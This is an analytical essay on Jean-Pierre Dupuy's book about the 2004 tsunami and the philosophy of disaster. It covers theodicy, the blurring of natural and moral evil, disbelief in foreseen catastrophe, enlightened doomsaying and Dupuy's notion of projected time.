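# Dupuy's Petite métaphysique des tsunamis and the failure to believe in foreseen catastrophe

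## The book and its argument about natural and moral evil

*Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* is a short essay on disaster and evil by Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher born in 1941. Seuil published it in Paris in 2005, within a year of the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The tsunami killed almost 226,000 people, most of them on Sumatra, as Ozer and De Longueville (2005) report in *Tsunami en Asie du Sud-Est*. Michigan State University Press published Malcolm DeBevoise's English translation, *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*, in 2015, with an appendix on the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. A Russian edition came out in 2019.

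Dupuy trained at the École polytechnique, the engineering school in Paris, and taught both there and at Stanford University. According to Schwager (2003) in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy als möglicher Referenzautor*, he founded the school's research centre in applied epistemology, which worked mainly on theoretical economics and cognitive science, and ran it from 1982 to 1999. René Girard, the theorist of violence and religion whose ideas appear throughout the tsunami book, also taught at Stanford. In a December 2015 tribute posted at rene-girard.fr (2015), Dupuy says he directs research at Imitatio, a San Francisco foundation that promotes Girard's work.

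In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published three years before the tsunami book, Dupuy set out a doctrine he calls enlightened doomsaying, which holds that people should treat a catastrophe as part of a fixed future so that they take it seriously enough to avoid it. The doctrine concerned catastrophes that people bring on themselves, so when Dupuy was first asked about the tsunami, he replied that he had nothing to say. Nikolai Afanasov quotes the passage in his review of the Russian edition, *"Mourning for the Future", or the Cartography of Apocalypse* (2020). In it, Dupuy says that natural disasters, however tragic, lay outside enlightened doomsaying.

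The way people talked about the wave seems to have drawn Dupuy in. Commentators soon found human causes for it, or at least for the number of deaths, since ruined coral reefs had failed to break its force. In Afanasov's account, Dupuy also remarks that the presence of European tourists on the beaches helped place this disaster among the great catastrophes of Western history. Decades earlier, people had used the word "tsunami" for the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. The book is about this tendency to speak of natural evil, the suffering that nature causes, as if it were moral evil, the suffering that people cause, and the reverse.

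### From Leibniz to Rousseau

Dupuy starts the story with theodicy, the defence of God's justice in the face of evil. He retold it in a lecture at the University of Tokyo in June 2011, *Un paradis habité par des meurtriers sans méchanceté* (2011). Augustine had argued that God did not will moral evil but had to permit it, because He made human beings free, and therefore free to choose wrongly. This answer satisfied Christians for a long time, but at the end of the seventeenth century the Calvinist Pierre Bayle attacked it with a jibe. He wrote that if he wanted to give his enemies a present, he could easily choose one that would hasten their ruin, and free will looked to him like that kind of present.

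Leibniz tried to rescue Augustine, first in the *Théodicée* of 1710. In Dupuy's summary, God has infinitely many possible worlds in His understanding and must create one. The choice cannot be arbitrary, because nothing happens without a sufficient reason, so God picks the world with the most perfection. This necessity is moral, not metaphysical, because choosing a worse world would have involved no contradiction, but a perfectly good being would not do it. The best world still contains some evil, because removing it would make the whole worse. What looks like evil to a finite creature is therefore, from the point of view of the whole, a sacrifice that serves the greater good, which Dupuy calls an effect of perspective.

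On the morning of 1 November 1755 an earthquake of about magnitude 8.5 struck Lisbon. The first of three tsunamis arrived some forty minutes later, and fires burned for five days in the districts that stayed dry. Strickland's *How Leibniz would have responded to the Lisbon earthquake* reports estimates of the death toll ranging from 10,000 to many times that number. The disaster does not strictly refute Leibniz, because his argument never depended on how much evil the best world contains. But Dupuy's claim is about what people could go on believing, and Voltaire's reaction supports it. Mosaic's *The Lisbon Earthquake* (2016) quotes his complaint that Leibniz does not tell him "why the innocent and the guilty suffer alike".

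Voltaire published his poem on the disaster in March 1756. Dupuy finds its attitude almost "post-modern", because it treats events as contingent and the chain of causes as unknowable. Rousseau replied in a letter of August 1756 that explained the disaster by human actions. Nature, he wrote, had not assembled twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys on that site. Had the inhabitants been more spread out and lived in lighter buildings, the damage would have been much smaller and perhaps nonexistent, because everyone would have fled at the first tremor and been twenty leagues away the next day, as cheerful as before. He also wrote that some of them died because they went back for their clothes, papers or money. Six years later, in *Émile*, he argued more generally that man should look no further for the author of evil, because it was man himself.

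Voltaire and Rousseau may have been closer than Dupuy's account suggests. *Paths of Providence*, a paper on their exchange, presents Rousseau as defending Providence, partly by holding humans responsible for the disaster. It also finds that both writers cared more about the practical consequences of their views than about the old metaphysics. This qualifies Dupuy's version, in which Rousseau "simply" puts man in the place of God. Dupuy draws that consequence from Rousseau's argument, and it is easier to see after two centuries in which many of Rousseau's readers gave up the God he was defending.

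Dupuy's account also differs from that of the philosopher Susan Neiman, whose history of modern thought about evil he cites. Neiman starts from an old division of evil into metaphysical evil (the finitude of created things), natural evil and moral evil, which a review in La Vie des idées (2023) sets out. In her account, as The New Republic summarises it, the modern distinction between natural and moral evil arose from the Lisbon earthquake. People stopped finding meaning in earthquakes and came to treat them as something to predict and control. Dupuy agrees about control, but he sees Rousseau as absorbing natural evil into moral evil rather than separating the two, so that an earthquake becomes another harm people have done to themselves.

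Dupuy has no doubt that the view that blames people for disasters has won. After the 2004 tsunami, he told his Tokyo audience, people said that urbanisation, tourism, fish farming and global warming had destroyed Thailand's coral and coastal mangroves, which could have slowed the wave. Less than a year later, the *New York Times* called Hurricane Katrina "the man-made disaster" in an editorial headline. He expected people to blame Japan too, and critics were already saying that it should never have built nuclear plants on an earthquake-prone coast.

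### An impossible anthropodicy

Dupuy regards Rousseau's victory as a trap. If humanity takes God's place as the one answerable for evil, it must justify itself, and only to itself, since nobody else is left to judge it. He calls this task anthropodicy, a word he credits in the Tokyo lecture to the philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch. In Dupuy (2005), *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles*, an article written weeks after Katrina, he describes the task as "impossible and unreasonable".

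Part of the reason is what humanity, as the defendant, has to answer for. Leibniz could defend God by appealing to a view of the whole that no creature has. Humanity cannot claim such a view in its own defense, and some of the charges against it concern things that no one did. The first scandal on Dupuy's list is finitude, the fact that people die and that they had no say in being born. Rousseau blamed people for their physical ills but made an exception for death. Dupuy thinks that a consistent follower will sooner or later drop the exception and treat death as a technical fault, and he cites transhumanists who already do. He thinks meaning is lost as a result, because a life with a beginning and an end is a story, and people cannot give meaning to something they are trying to get rid of.

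Dupuy also objects that, with Rousseau, evil is reduced to a "problem" and everything outside human will is left out, even chance. Yet a free society depends on limiting itself. Rousseau knew this, and wanted citizens to be bound by the laws of the city as they are by the laws of nature, even though they knew they had written the city's laws themselves. People who dream of making nature to order can no longer take its laws as a model for limits of this kind.

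Dupuy denies siding with Voltaire against Rousseau ("Nothing could be farther from the truth"), though his argument could be read that way. A few pages earlier, he compares Voltaire's lesson with what the columnist David Brooks wrote after the 2004 tsunami, and sums up both by saying that only people who dare to look into meaninglessness can feel true compassion. Daniel DeForest London, who quotes both passages in a review for COV&R (2020), the bulletin of a society for the study of Girard's ideas, reads the book as a call to accept responsibility for catastrophe and stop blaming God. Afanasov likewise reads Dupuy as starting from human freedom, placing evil in the moral world, and rejecting Voltaire's advice to cultivate one's garden as no longer useful to anyone.

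The texts fit together best if Dupuy accepts Rousseau's claim that people cause much of their own suffering but rejects the conclusion that they can list their sufferings as problems and solve them one by one. Enlightened doomsaying depends on the first claim, because a warning is pointless unless the people who hear it could act differently.

### Crimes that look like natural disasters

Dupuy argues that the movement reversed in the twentieth century, when moral evil grew so large that people began to describe it as a natural event. He calls the third chapter "The Naturalization of Evil".

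Dupuy's first case is Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Hannah Arendt, who reported on his trial in Jerusalem, saw him less as a monster than as a man who did not think. Dupuy identifies his failing as a "lack of imagination". Afanasov notes that Dupuy does not follow Arendt on every point but accepts her main conclusion, that ordinary short-sightedness can produce evil on a planetary scale without a villain on the same scale. When no intention matches the size of the crime, the question of why it happened has no moral answer. Dupuy writes that there are only causes, as blind as those by which a wave carries off one person and spares the next.

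He then applies the case to his readers. In London's account, Eichmann's ability to keep his mental balance while he carried out the Final Solution should worry people who go about their daily tasks while the "silent tsunamis" of preventable disease kill millions. The comparison is fair in that both fail to picture what their conduct does or allows. But it is wrong if it suggests equal guilt, because Eichmann arranged the transports himself, whereas the others only fail to prevent distant epidemics.

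Günther Anders, a German philosopher and Arendt's first husband, gave Dupuy the general form of the idea. In an English version of the Tokyo lecture, *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (2021), Dupuy explains that for Anders the lack of imagination afflicts not just one man but everyone whose power to act, including the power to destroy, has outgrown the human condition. Evil then no longer depends on the intentions of the people who commit it. Dupuy calls this the central theme of his thinking on evil. He later applied it to nuclear power, where he assumes that the operators are competent and honest and concludes that this makes the danger worse.

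Hiroshima is the second case. Here Dupuy draws on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who protested against honouring President Truman in a privately printed pamphlet, Anscombe (1956). The usual defence of the bombing is that an invasion of Japan would have killed more people. The aircraft sent to film the mission was even named *Necessary Evil*. Dupuy answers with a comparison he credits to Anscombe, which Afanasov reproduces. Suppose that early in 1945 the Allies had decided to force a quick German surrender, and so save many soldiers, by killing the hundreds of thousands of civilians in two Ruhr cities. How would this have differed morally from what the Nazis did in Czechoslovakia and Poland, or from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?

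The second question is harder for a defender of the bomb, because the calculation is the same and only the victims differ. Anscombe answers the first. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Kamm versus Anscombe* (2007), she writes that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, and that killing them as an end in itself is murder too, though in her part of the world only the Nazis had so far practised it. So she did see a difference between the two, but not one that would excuse the Allies. Oxford University Press's *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war* discusses her objection to the Allied war aim. That objection matters here because the choice is limited to an invasion or a bomb only if one insists on unconditional surrender. The defence of Hiroshima also has the same form as Leibniz's argument, in which a lesser evil is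 justified because it prevents a greater one, except that human beings now make the calculation instead of God, and they make it with other people's lives.

Dupuy's most striking evidence comes from the diary Anders kept in 1958, when he went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki for an international congress against nuclear weapons. The survivors he met never spoke of the culprits and bore no grudge, which he could not understand. They talked of the bombing as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami. Dupuy compares this with the Jewish preference for the word *Shoah* over "Holocaust". He says *Shoah* means a natural catastrophe, in particular a tidal wave. He concludes that people are tempted to naturalise evil when they can no longer think about what they have suffered or done.

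This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole age. The first piece is the diary of a single visitor who had come to campaign against the bomb. The argument from *Shoah* is weaker still, because London gives another reason for preferring that word. "Holocaust" means a whole burnt offering, which implies that someone sacrificed six million Jews to a deity. People who avoid "Holocaust" for that reason are rejecting a religious reading of the murders, but they do not necessarily ignore the murderers' role.

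### Three kinds of victim

Dupuy uses the religious word to introduce Girard's theory. Girard held that human beings imitate one another's desires, and that the resulting rivalry can spread until it threatens to destroy a community. In *On War and Apocalypse*, published in First Things, he says that early societies survived by turning their violence on a single victim, whom they regarded as both guilty of the disorder and able to restore order. They later re-enacted the killing as ritual sacrifice. The mechanism works only while those involved mistakenly believe that the violence comes from the victim or from a god, and not from themselves.

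Dupuy distinguishes victims of nature, victims of violence and sacred victims as three separate orders, and argues that much moral blindness comes from putting people in the wrong one. Calling Hiroshima a tsunami treats victims of violence as victims of nature, and calling the murder of the Jews a holocaust treats them as sacred victims. Both descriptions hide the killers, and Dupuy ends the discussion with a plea: "It is time to abandon the tsunami as a universal metaphor for catastrophe." He had already found a hint of the same mechanism in Rousseau, who traced evil to *amour-propre*, the need for recognition at other people's expense. In Dupuy's reading, Rousseau thereby showed that social order is built "on the backs of scapegoats".

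Dupuy mainly takes from Girard the idea that people can produce a force together and experience it as coming from outside, and he applies it well beyond sacrifice. In a passage that Afanasov quotes, he writes that humanity's rush towards the abyss also has this form, in that everyone helps to keep it going and each person takes it for an external command that nobody can escape. He needs Girard least here, since economists describe arms races and depleted fisheries in much the same way without any theory of the sacred. Girard's theory adds an explanation of why the participants do not see their own part, but a reader who doubts Girard's history of religion will doubt that explanation as well.

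### Hazard, vulnerability and Hurricane Katrina

Although Dupuy argues that confusing the two kinds of evil hides responsibility, in the Katrina article he attacks people who look for human causes behind floods and earthquakes. He quotes a text that a French association for sustainable development had prepared for a debate in January 2005. According to the text, a risk combines a hazard, such as an earthquake, with the vulnerability of what people have built. Strong earthquakes often pass unnoticed because they strike where no one lives, so the text attributes the catastrophe to social vulnerability. It adds that the United Nations decade for disaster reduction, which closed in 2000, had led to the conclusion that one should no longer speak of "natural catastrophes". Dupuy calls this a confusion of categories and blames Rousseau for it.

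Disaster researchers welcome Rousseau as a forerunner. *Rousseau on Hazard and Habitability* (2022) finds the beginnings of a social interpretation of disasters in his work. It draws on the sociologist Russell Dynes, who in 2000 described Rousseau's exchange with Voltaire as the emergence of a social-science view.

Katrina, which hit the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, fits the researchers' argument very well. Nobody had maintained the levees around New Orleans for years, and the Louisiana national guardsmen who might have helped were in Iraq. Dupuy reports these facts himself and describes a society weakened by inequality and underfunded public services, whose elite had abandoned the poor. In Tokyo he said that people had called the 2004 tsunami man-made "with good reason". He and the researchers agree on why so many people died.

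Dupuy objects to where the view leads, but the text he quotes does not go very far in that direction. It states explicitly that the natural hazard exists and that nobody can prevent it. Something therefore remains outside human control, which Dupuy accuses the followers of Rousseau of denying. The conclusion he fears requires a further step, from "better levees would have saved lives" to "man is the author of every evil he suffers", which Rousseau took in *Émile*. An engineer who studies levees does not need to take it, although the proposal to drop the word "natural" altogether does tend in that direction.

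The warning is stronger when applied to blame. *La passion des catastrophes* (2009), a review essay, quotes the view that modern societies handle calamities much as people did in 1600, by finding a fault, though they now accuse a collective way of life instead of the individual sinner. Dupuy saw something like this after Katrina. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had united Americans behind their president against an outside enemy, but the hurricane divided them, and one side held the government *entirely* responsible. He found it paradoxical that a terrorist attack, a deliberate human act, should seem more external than a storm. But holding a government to account for its levees is not scapegoating in Girard's sense, because officials who let a levee decay did cause some of the flooding, whereas a scapegoat is blamed for disorder he did not cause.

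Dupuy then goes further than the disaster researchers. He thinks future droughts, cyclones and tsunamis, and the weather itself, will be the unintended products of processes that people have started in nature. This is reasonable for droughts and cyclones in a warming climate, but not for tsunamis, since an undersea earthquake can cause one whatever people have done to the atmosphere. If he is right about the rest, people help create the hazard as well as the vulnerability, and his own argument shrinks the category of natural catastrophe that he set out to defend. He therefore gives the researchers a further argument instead of answering them, though he also warns about the pride that may come with it.

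Readers have had trouble telling which of these positions Dupuy holds. London admires the book but finds it hard to know whether Dupuy agrees with the philosophers he summarises or is criticising them, and notes that Dupuy himself stops at one point to ask whether he has lost the thread, then assures the reader that he has not. Afanasov is harsher, complaining that the narrative is disjointed and lacks clearly stated conclusions, and he thinks the book is inaccessible to anyone who does not already know Girard, Anders or Dupuy's other work. The complaint is fair. In the treatment of Rousseau, for example, readers need the Katrina article and the Tokyo lecture to work out what Dupuy objects to. Afanasov finds the history of ideas much harder to make out than the book's practical purpose, which is to reach people who know that a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it.

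## Why people do not believe in catastrophes they know are coming

Dupuy writes in the tsunami book, in a passage Afanasov quotes, that each time he has looked at a grave threat, he has found that people know about it but do not act, because they do not believe what they know and cannot picture what would follow from it. He had already argued this in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, which has a chapter called "Knowing Is Not Believing", as Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the 2023 English translation.

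Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it, so Dupuy must mean more by belief than agreeing that something is true. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy says that a prophet's words may rest on sound knowledge and still fail to enter "the system of beliefs" of those who hear them. In this sense, people believe in a catastrophe when they plan on the assumption that it will happen, as they do with winter.

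Dupuy's main example is global warming. Ignorance does not explain the failure to act, because scientists had made warming known more than a quarter of a century before he wrote. Doubt does not explain it either. Forecasts of warming by the end of the century ran from two to six degrees, but half of that range came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions, and Dupuy finds it absurd to suppose that people fail to act because they cannot predict their own reaction. Disbelief also differs from indifference, because an indifferent person has taken in the disaster and does not mind it, while the people Dupuy describes do mind and are shocked when it comes.

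People's shock at an event they had predicted matters to Dupuy's argument because it is evidence, separate from their failure to act, that they knew the event was coming but did not believe it. If "belief" only meant whatever makes people act, every failure to act would prove disbelief by definition, and no case could count against his claim.

### Noah in mourning

Dupuy takes his model of a successful warning from a parable by Günther Anders, which he quotes at length from *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972). Noah is tired of predicting a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which custom allows only when a man is mourning a beloved child or his wife. In the city, a small crowd gathers and asks him who has died. He tells them that many have died and that they themselves are the dead. The crowd is amused and asks when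 this happened, and he answers that it happened tomorrow.

Noah explains that the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and everything that now exists will never have existed. Nobody will be left to remember the dead, so he has come to mourn them today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and enters his workshop. That evening a carpenter comes and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer arrives, says it is raining over the mountains, and makes the same offer.

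An ordinary warning has the form "this will happen unless you do something". It leaves listeners in the present, considering one possibility among several, and they can put off deciding until they know more. Mourning carries no such condition, because people mourn only those who have already died. To make sense of Noah's mourning clothes, the crowd has to imagine itself after the flood, looking back on its own death. The clothes also attract attention, since people who have stopped listening to forecasts will still ask about a bereavement. Dupuy bases his remedy, projected time, on this shift from looking ahead to a catastrophe to looking back on it.

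The parable illustrates the idea but is no evidence that it works, since Anders made up the outcome. In it, only two men come to the door, and one of them has noticed the rain. Tonaki (2021), writing about the Fukushima accident, expects such a prophet to fail. People usually think that anyone who speaks as if a catastrophe had already happened is mad, as in Akira Kurosawa's film *I Live in Fear* (1955). Tonaki thinks they mock even a well-founded forecast because nothing yet exists that could prove it true. This explanation is simpler than that of Dupuy, who thinks people can be certain of a catastrophe and remain unmoved.

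### The evidence for disbelief

Dupuy takes one example from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination until the very end, even on the railway platform at Birkenau. He answered with an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist. The example is good evidence that people disbelieved, but weaker evidence that they knew what was coming, because the SS deceived the deportees about where they were going and few of them could check the rumours. A theory about the future also cannot explain why the people on the platform rejected something that was already happening because it was too evil to be true.

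The philosopher Henri Bergson is a better witness, since he described both states in himself. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in April 2005, Dupuy quotes Bergson's memory of August 1914. Until then, a war with Germany had seemed to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When he learned that Germany had declared war, he was shocked, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily such an enormous event had become real. He had thought the war likely and still had not expected it, which is the gap Dupuy means. However, this is one man's recollection, published many years later.

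After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people said that the worst horror had now become possible. Dupuy points out that this implies it had not been possible before, although by common sense it must have been, since it happened. Afanasov notes that the book often refers to American intelligence services that could not believe in such an attack. The official commission of inquiry listed a lack of imagination among the government's failures. But the agencies held scattered pieces of information about the plot that nobody had put together, so a good part of the failure was ordinary ignorance rather than disbelief.

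Dupuy's only general finding is an "inverse principle of risk evaluation", by which a community recognises a risk to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. He credits it to "an English researcher" working from numerous examples, but neither the Stanford paper nor its earlier French version, *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy 2003), names the researcher or gives any of the examples, so the principle is a plausible conjecture. Dupuy uses it to explain why people who would have to give up what they regard as progress prefer not to see the danger. It also suggests an easier remedy than his own. If people admit a danger once they see a way out, campaigners might do better to show them one than to make the disaster more vivid.

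### An argument from time

Wishful thinking of this kind is a matter of psychology. Dupuy thinks there is a deeper obstacle in how people understand time, and Chou (2009), in *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy*, a record of a seminar Dupuy taught at Stanford, reproduces slides that list the two separately. The reasoning he attributes to people goes as follows:

1. People are free, so they could act otherwise than they will.
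2. What they will do is therefore not yet settled. "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is today neither true nor false.
3. The future is therefore not real.
4. Nobody can know what is not real, and it casts no shadow on the present. It contains nothing to fear or to hope for.
5. People therefore do not believe in a coming catastrophe, even when they have every reason to know that it is coming.

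Dupuy claims that people reason this way without noticing. He calls the inference that the future is unreal because we have free will "a sheer logical fallacy", and refers readers to his 2002 book for the work needed to show this.

If they do, a catastrophe can become credible only by happening. Dupuy borrows from Bergson's remark that an artist creates the possible at the same time as the real. Nobody thinks of a symphony as possible before it is written, yet once it exists it seems to have been possible all along. This makes disasters hard to prevent, because people must believe in them beforehand in order to act. If people do prevent a disaster, it goes on seeming impossible and their efforts look wasted.

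Once a catastrophe has happened, it soon seems ordinary. Less than a month after the World Trade Center fell, Dupuy says, the American authorities had to remind citizens how serious the attack had been. Tonaki found something similar in Fukushima, where residents reject the word "catastrophe" because they are still there and life goes on. They reject it even though builders have put up a sea wall along the coast, which he says is 15 metres high and 400 kilometres long.

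The argument from time has a serious weakness as a description of how people think, because it would apply to everything in the future. An operation next week is no more real than a flood next century, and it also depends on what free people decide, yet patients lie awake worrying about it. People also save for old age and insure their houses. Something else must explain why people fear some future events and not others, since all future events are equally unreal.

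The argument also starts from free action, which earthquakes do not involve. If it were right, people should find a coming tsunami easier to believe in than a coming war. This is a difficulty for the thesis, which Dupuy restates in a book about tsunamis. Childs makes a related complaint that in the 2002 book Dupuy never properly explains how natural catastrophes relate to those that people cause.

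Some people do hold the view of time that Dupuy describes. The slides in Chou quote two French futurists, Bertrand de Jouvenel and Michel Godet. De Jouvenel saw the future as a realm of "possibles", not of true or false, and Godet wrote in 1996 that the future "is not written anywhere". But Godet welcomed this, because he thought that a wholly certain future would make the present unlivable and that an open one gives people a reason to act. So a person can think the future unreal and still work to change it.

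These objections do not rule out a narrower claim, that people may find it hard to believe in a kind of event that has never happened to them, however good the forecast is. Bergson's memory of 1914 and the reactions to September 11 support this claim, which does not assume that people hold a theory of time.

### The precautionary principle

Governments already had a rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage. Dupuy takes his wording from the Barnier law, a French environmental statute of 1995, which also requires the measures to be effective, proportionate and economically acceptable in cost. In the English version he attributes the same wording to the Maastricht treaty, but the treaty names the principle without defining it.

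Dupuy's main objection to the precautionary principle is that it misidentifies why people fail to act. It forbids them to use uncertainty as a reason for delay, which assumes that uncertainty is what delays them. If that were true, governments would have prevented the disasters they were sure of before they had the principle, and hesitated only over the rest. Dupuy says they prevented nothing and waited for each catastrophe to occur. He calls uncertainty "at most an alibi" and argues that more research, which he expects every precautionary policy to call for, will not make anyone believe the results.

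Dupuy's history is too sweeping, since governments were building sea defences and vaccinating children long before anyone spoke of precaution. His charge also treats the precautionary principle, a rule about what people should do, as a theory of why they do not do it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) gives the usual formulation, that people should take measures against a possible catastrophe even if science has not fully established the cause. Someone can accept this and agree with Dupuy that uncertainty is only an excuse. If he is right, a rule that removes the excuse is worth having. Dupuy's best reply is that officials who do not believe in the danger will find another excuse, such as that a measure is not "proportionate" or exceeds an "acceptable cost".

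Olivier Godard, a French economist, defends the precautionary principle for the qualifications that Dupuy dislikes. Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, argues that the principle calls for early action but keeps the measures provisional and proportionate. He also warns against drifting into catastrophism by looking only at possible damage and giving equal weight to every hypothesis that nobody has refuted. This is a difficulty for Dupuy, because most alarming hypotheses about new products turn out to be wrong, and a public that believed all of them would be no safer. However, Godard is thinking of cases like a suspect chemical, where the knowledge is missing, while Dupuy is thinking of global warming, where he says the experts already know. Dupuy's charge holds only for the second kind of case. The principle entered French and European law despite the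 dispute, as Godard (2026) recalls in *On the Precautionary Principle*.

### People who believe and still do nothing

People may fail to act against a catastrophe even when they believe it is coming. Suppose a protective measure would cost me 100 and bring a benefit of 1 to each of 1,000 people, including me. The group would gain 1,000, but I would lose 99. If all 1,000 of us paid for such a measure, each would gain 1,000 and pay 100, ending up 900 better off. Yet whatever the others do, I am 99 better off if I don't pay. I can therefore fully believe in the danger and still do nothing, unless I care about the others or someone makes us all pay.

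Much of what Dupuy says about the climate fits this account. He writes that the United States will not give up its way of life, that European governments conceal what further cuts would cost, and that China, India and Brazil will not listen to rich countries that refuse to change. This is a dispute over who should pay. He adds that politicians look only a few years ahead and only within their own borders, and that experts keep quiet in public because they fear causing a panic. The last point is hard to reconcile with his thesis, since people who could not believe in a catastrophe would not panic when they heard of it.

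Disbelief may still explain why so few voters demand a law that would make everyone contribute. People who fully believed in the danger would want such a law even if none of them would act alone. But they might not demand it if they distrusted the government that would enforce it or doubted that other countries would follow, so the lack of demand does not prove disbelief.

Cases in which the person who pays for a precaution also benefits from it make a cleaner test, because that person gains nothing by leaving it to the neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risk of human extinction, discusses one such case in his 2008 paper on cognitive biases and global risks. People who live on flood plains often do not buy flood insurance, even when the state subsidises it so heavily that it costs far less than it is worth. Yudkowsky cites the suggestion that they cannot conceive of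 a flood larger than those they remember. He attributes this to availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. His explanation is close to the narrower version of Dupuy's claim, but it relies on a mental shortcut rather than a view of time. It also has the advantage of predicting that people who remember a recent flood will be the ones who take precautions.

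Yudkowsky also describes an experiment in which students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but groups of three did so only 38 per cent of the time, apparently because each student took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Similarly, if most people do nothing about a larger danger because acting is expensive, their neighbours may conclude that there is nothing to fear.

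### Who heeded the warnings in 2004

The tsunami that gave Dupuy's book its title also struck Simeulue, an island off Sumatra close to the earthquake's epicentre. Waves of more than ten metres reached its northern end within about ten minutes, too soon for any official warning. The usual count is seven dead out of some 78,000 inhabitants. In a 2006 study of the island, Brian McAdoo and colleagues credited an oral tradition about *smong*, the local word for a tsunami. Since a deadly wave in 1907, families had told their children to run to the hills if a strong earthquake came and the sea drew back. The tradition was not the only reason so few people died, because the hills were close and the waves were much lower in the south, where more people lived.

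The islanders of Simeulue ran from a wave they had not seen, although they were as free as anyone else and their future was no more real. This counts against the argument from time. It fits the narrower claim well, because the event had already happened there once and the story had kept it familiar. It also fits the inverse principle, since the story included a solution. Unlike cutting emissions, running uphill takes little effort and saves the person who runs, so nobody had a reason to wait for the others.

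Afanasov suggests that a tsunami suits Dupuy's idea of catastrophe because it is almost impossible to predict, and people on a beach notice nothing until the last moments. The Indian Ocean had no warning system in 2004, and most of the tsunami's victims died without having known of any danger, so their deaths are a poor example of people failing to believe what they know. But Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old English girl on holiday in Phuket, recognised the signs from a recent geography lesson, and about a hundred people left the beach in time. She had never seen a tsunami, so people can come to believe in a danger without having experienced it.

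The closest match to Anders's Noah was Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's meteorological department. In 1998 he warned that a tsunami could strike the country's south-west coast. Officials dismissed him as a scaremonger who would drive away tourists. The risk of losing tourists gave them a reason to reject the warning whether or not they believed it. After the tsunami struck, the government put him in charge of setting up a national warning centre.

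## Enlightened doomsaying and the view of time behind it

If Thai officials had acted on Smith Dharmasaroja's warning in 1998, the wave would still have come, but far fewer people would have died. His critics could then have gone on calling him a scaremonger, because a warning that prevents the disaster it predicts ends up looking mistaken.

Dupuy often returns to the biblical prophet Jonah, who had this problem. Shores (2022) retells the story in *Diabolical Diagramming*. God orders Jonah to threaten the wicked city of Nineveh, but he runs away and goes there only after three days in the belly of a fish. He announces that the city will fall in forty days. The people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. In Dupuy's reading, Jonah fled because he foresaw this outcome and did not want to become a false prophet.

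Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who had studied with Anders, defended such prophets in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In a passage that Dupuy quotes, Jonas writes that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and that it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists later because things went well, since being wrong may have been their merit. In his 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy infers that an effective prophet must publicly announce a future that he knows his announcement will prevent. Jonas's defense therefore answers the charge that the prophet is foolish, but it makes him insincere. Dupuy wants a prophet who can tell the truth and still avert the catastrophe.

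### Two views of time

Everyday warnings do not raise this difficulty. The French traffic service Bison futé predicts traffic jams so that enough drivers will travel at other times. It describes the jam that would form if nobody changed plans, and nobody accuses the service of lying when the road stays clear. Such warnings belong to what Dupuy calls occurring time, the ordinary view of time as a tree of possible futures, only one of which becomes real. The jam lies on a branch the drivers did not take. It will always be true that the jam could have formed, which is why avoiding it made sense.

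In projected time, Dupuy's alternative, there is only one future and it is fixed. Time forms a loop in which people anticipate the future, and their reactions to it bring it about. Dupuy thinks modern societies already work this way much of the time. People treat the result of an election or a forecast of economic growth as if it were already fixed, while knowing that they will produce it themselves. His best example is French economic planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, who ran it in the early 1960s. The economist Roger Guesnerie said it aimed to produce an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real. If firms expect demand to grow at the planned rate, they invest accordingly, and demand grows.

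Prevention in the usual sense is impossible in projected time. People can prevent a flood only if it could happen, since otherwise they have no reason to act, and it then doesn't happen. Both conditions can hold if there are several possible futures. But if there is only one future, whatever never happens was never possible, so a flood that people had prevented would never have been a threat. Dupuy accepts this consequence and concludes that prudence must take some other form.

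Dupuy makes necessity retrospective to try to stop the fixed future from becoming a fate that leaves people idle. Until an event happens, it may fail to happen, but once it has happened, it becomes true that it was always going to. He compares this with tragedy, in which Oedipus kills his father in a chance encounter at a crossroads and also fulfils his destiny. People do talk about accidents this way afterwards, but a warning has to work beforehand, when by this account the event is not yet necessary. This is why Dupuy needs Anders's Noah, who looks back on the flood as if it had already happened.

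### Forecasts that survive being heard

A forecaster in projected time must allow for the effect of the forecast itself. Dupuy says the forecaster has to look for a fixed point, a forecast that still comes true after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a flood would kill 1,000 people if nobody expected it, and a public forecast of x deaths leads people to take precautions that cut the toll to 1,000 − 0.9x. A forecaster who ignores this reaction announces 1,000 deaths, and 100 people die. If he announces 100 before the next such flood, people take fewer precautions and 910 die. A forecast comes true only if x = 1,000 − 0.9x, which makes x about 526. If he keeps announcing the last toll as the next forecast, his forecasts swing above and below 526 by slowly shrinking amounts. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, ask for continual revision of this general kind, because no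 single forecast stays valid once people have reacted to it.

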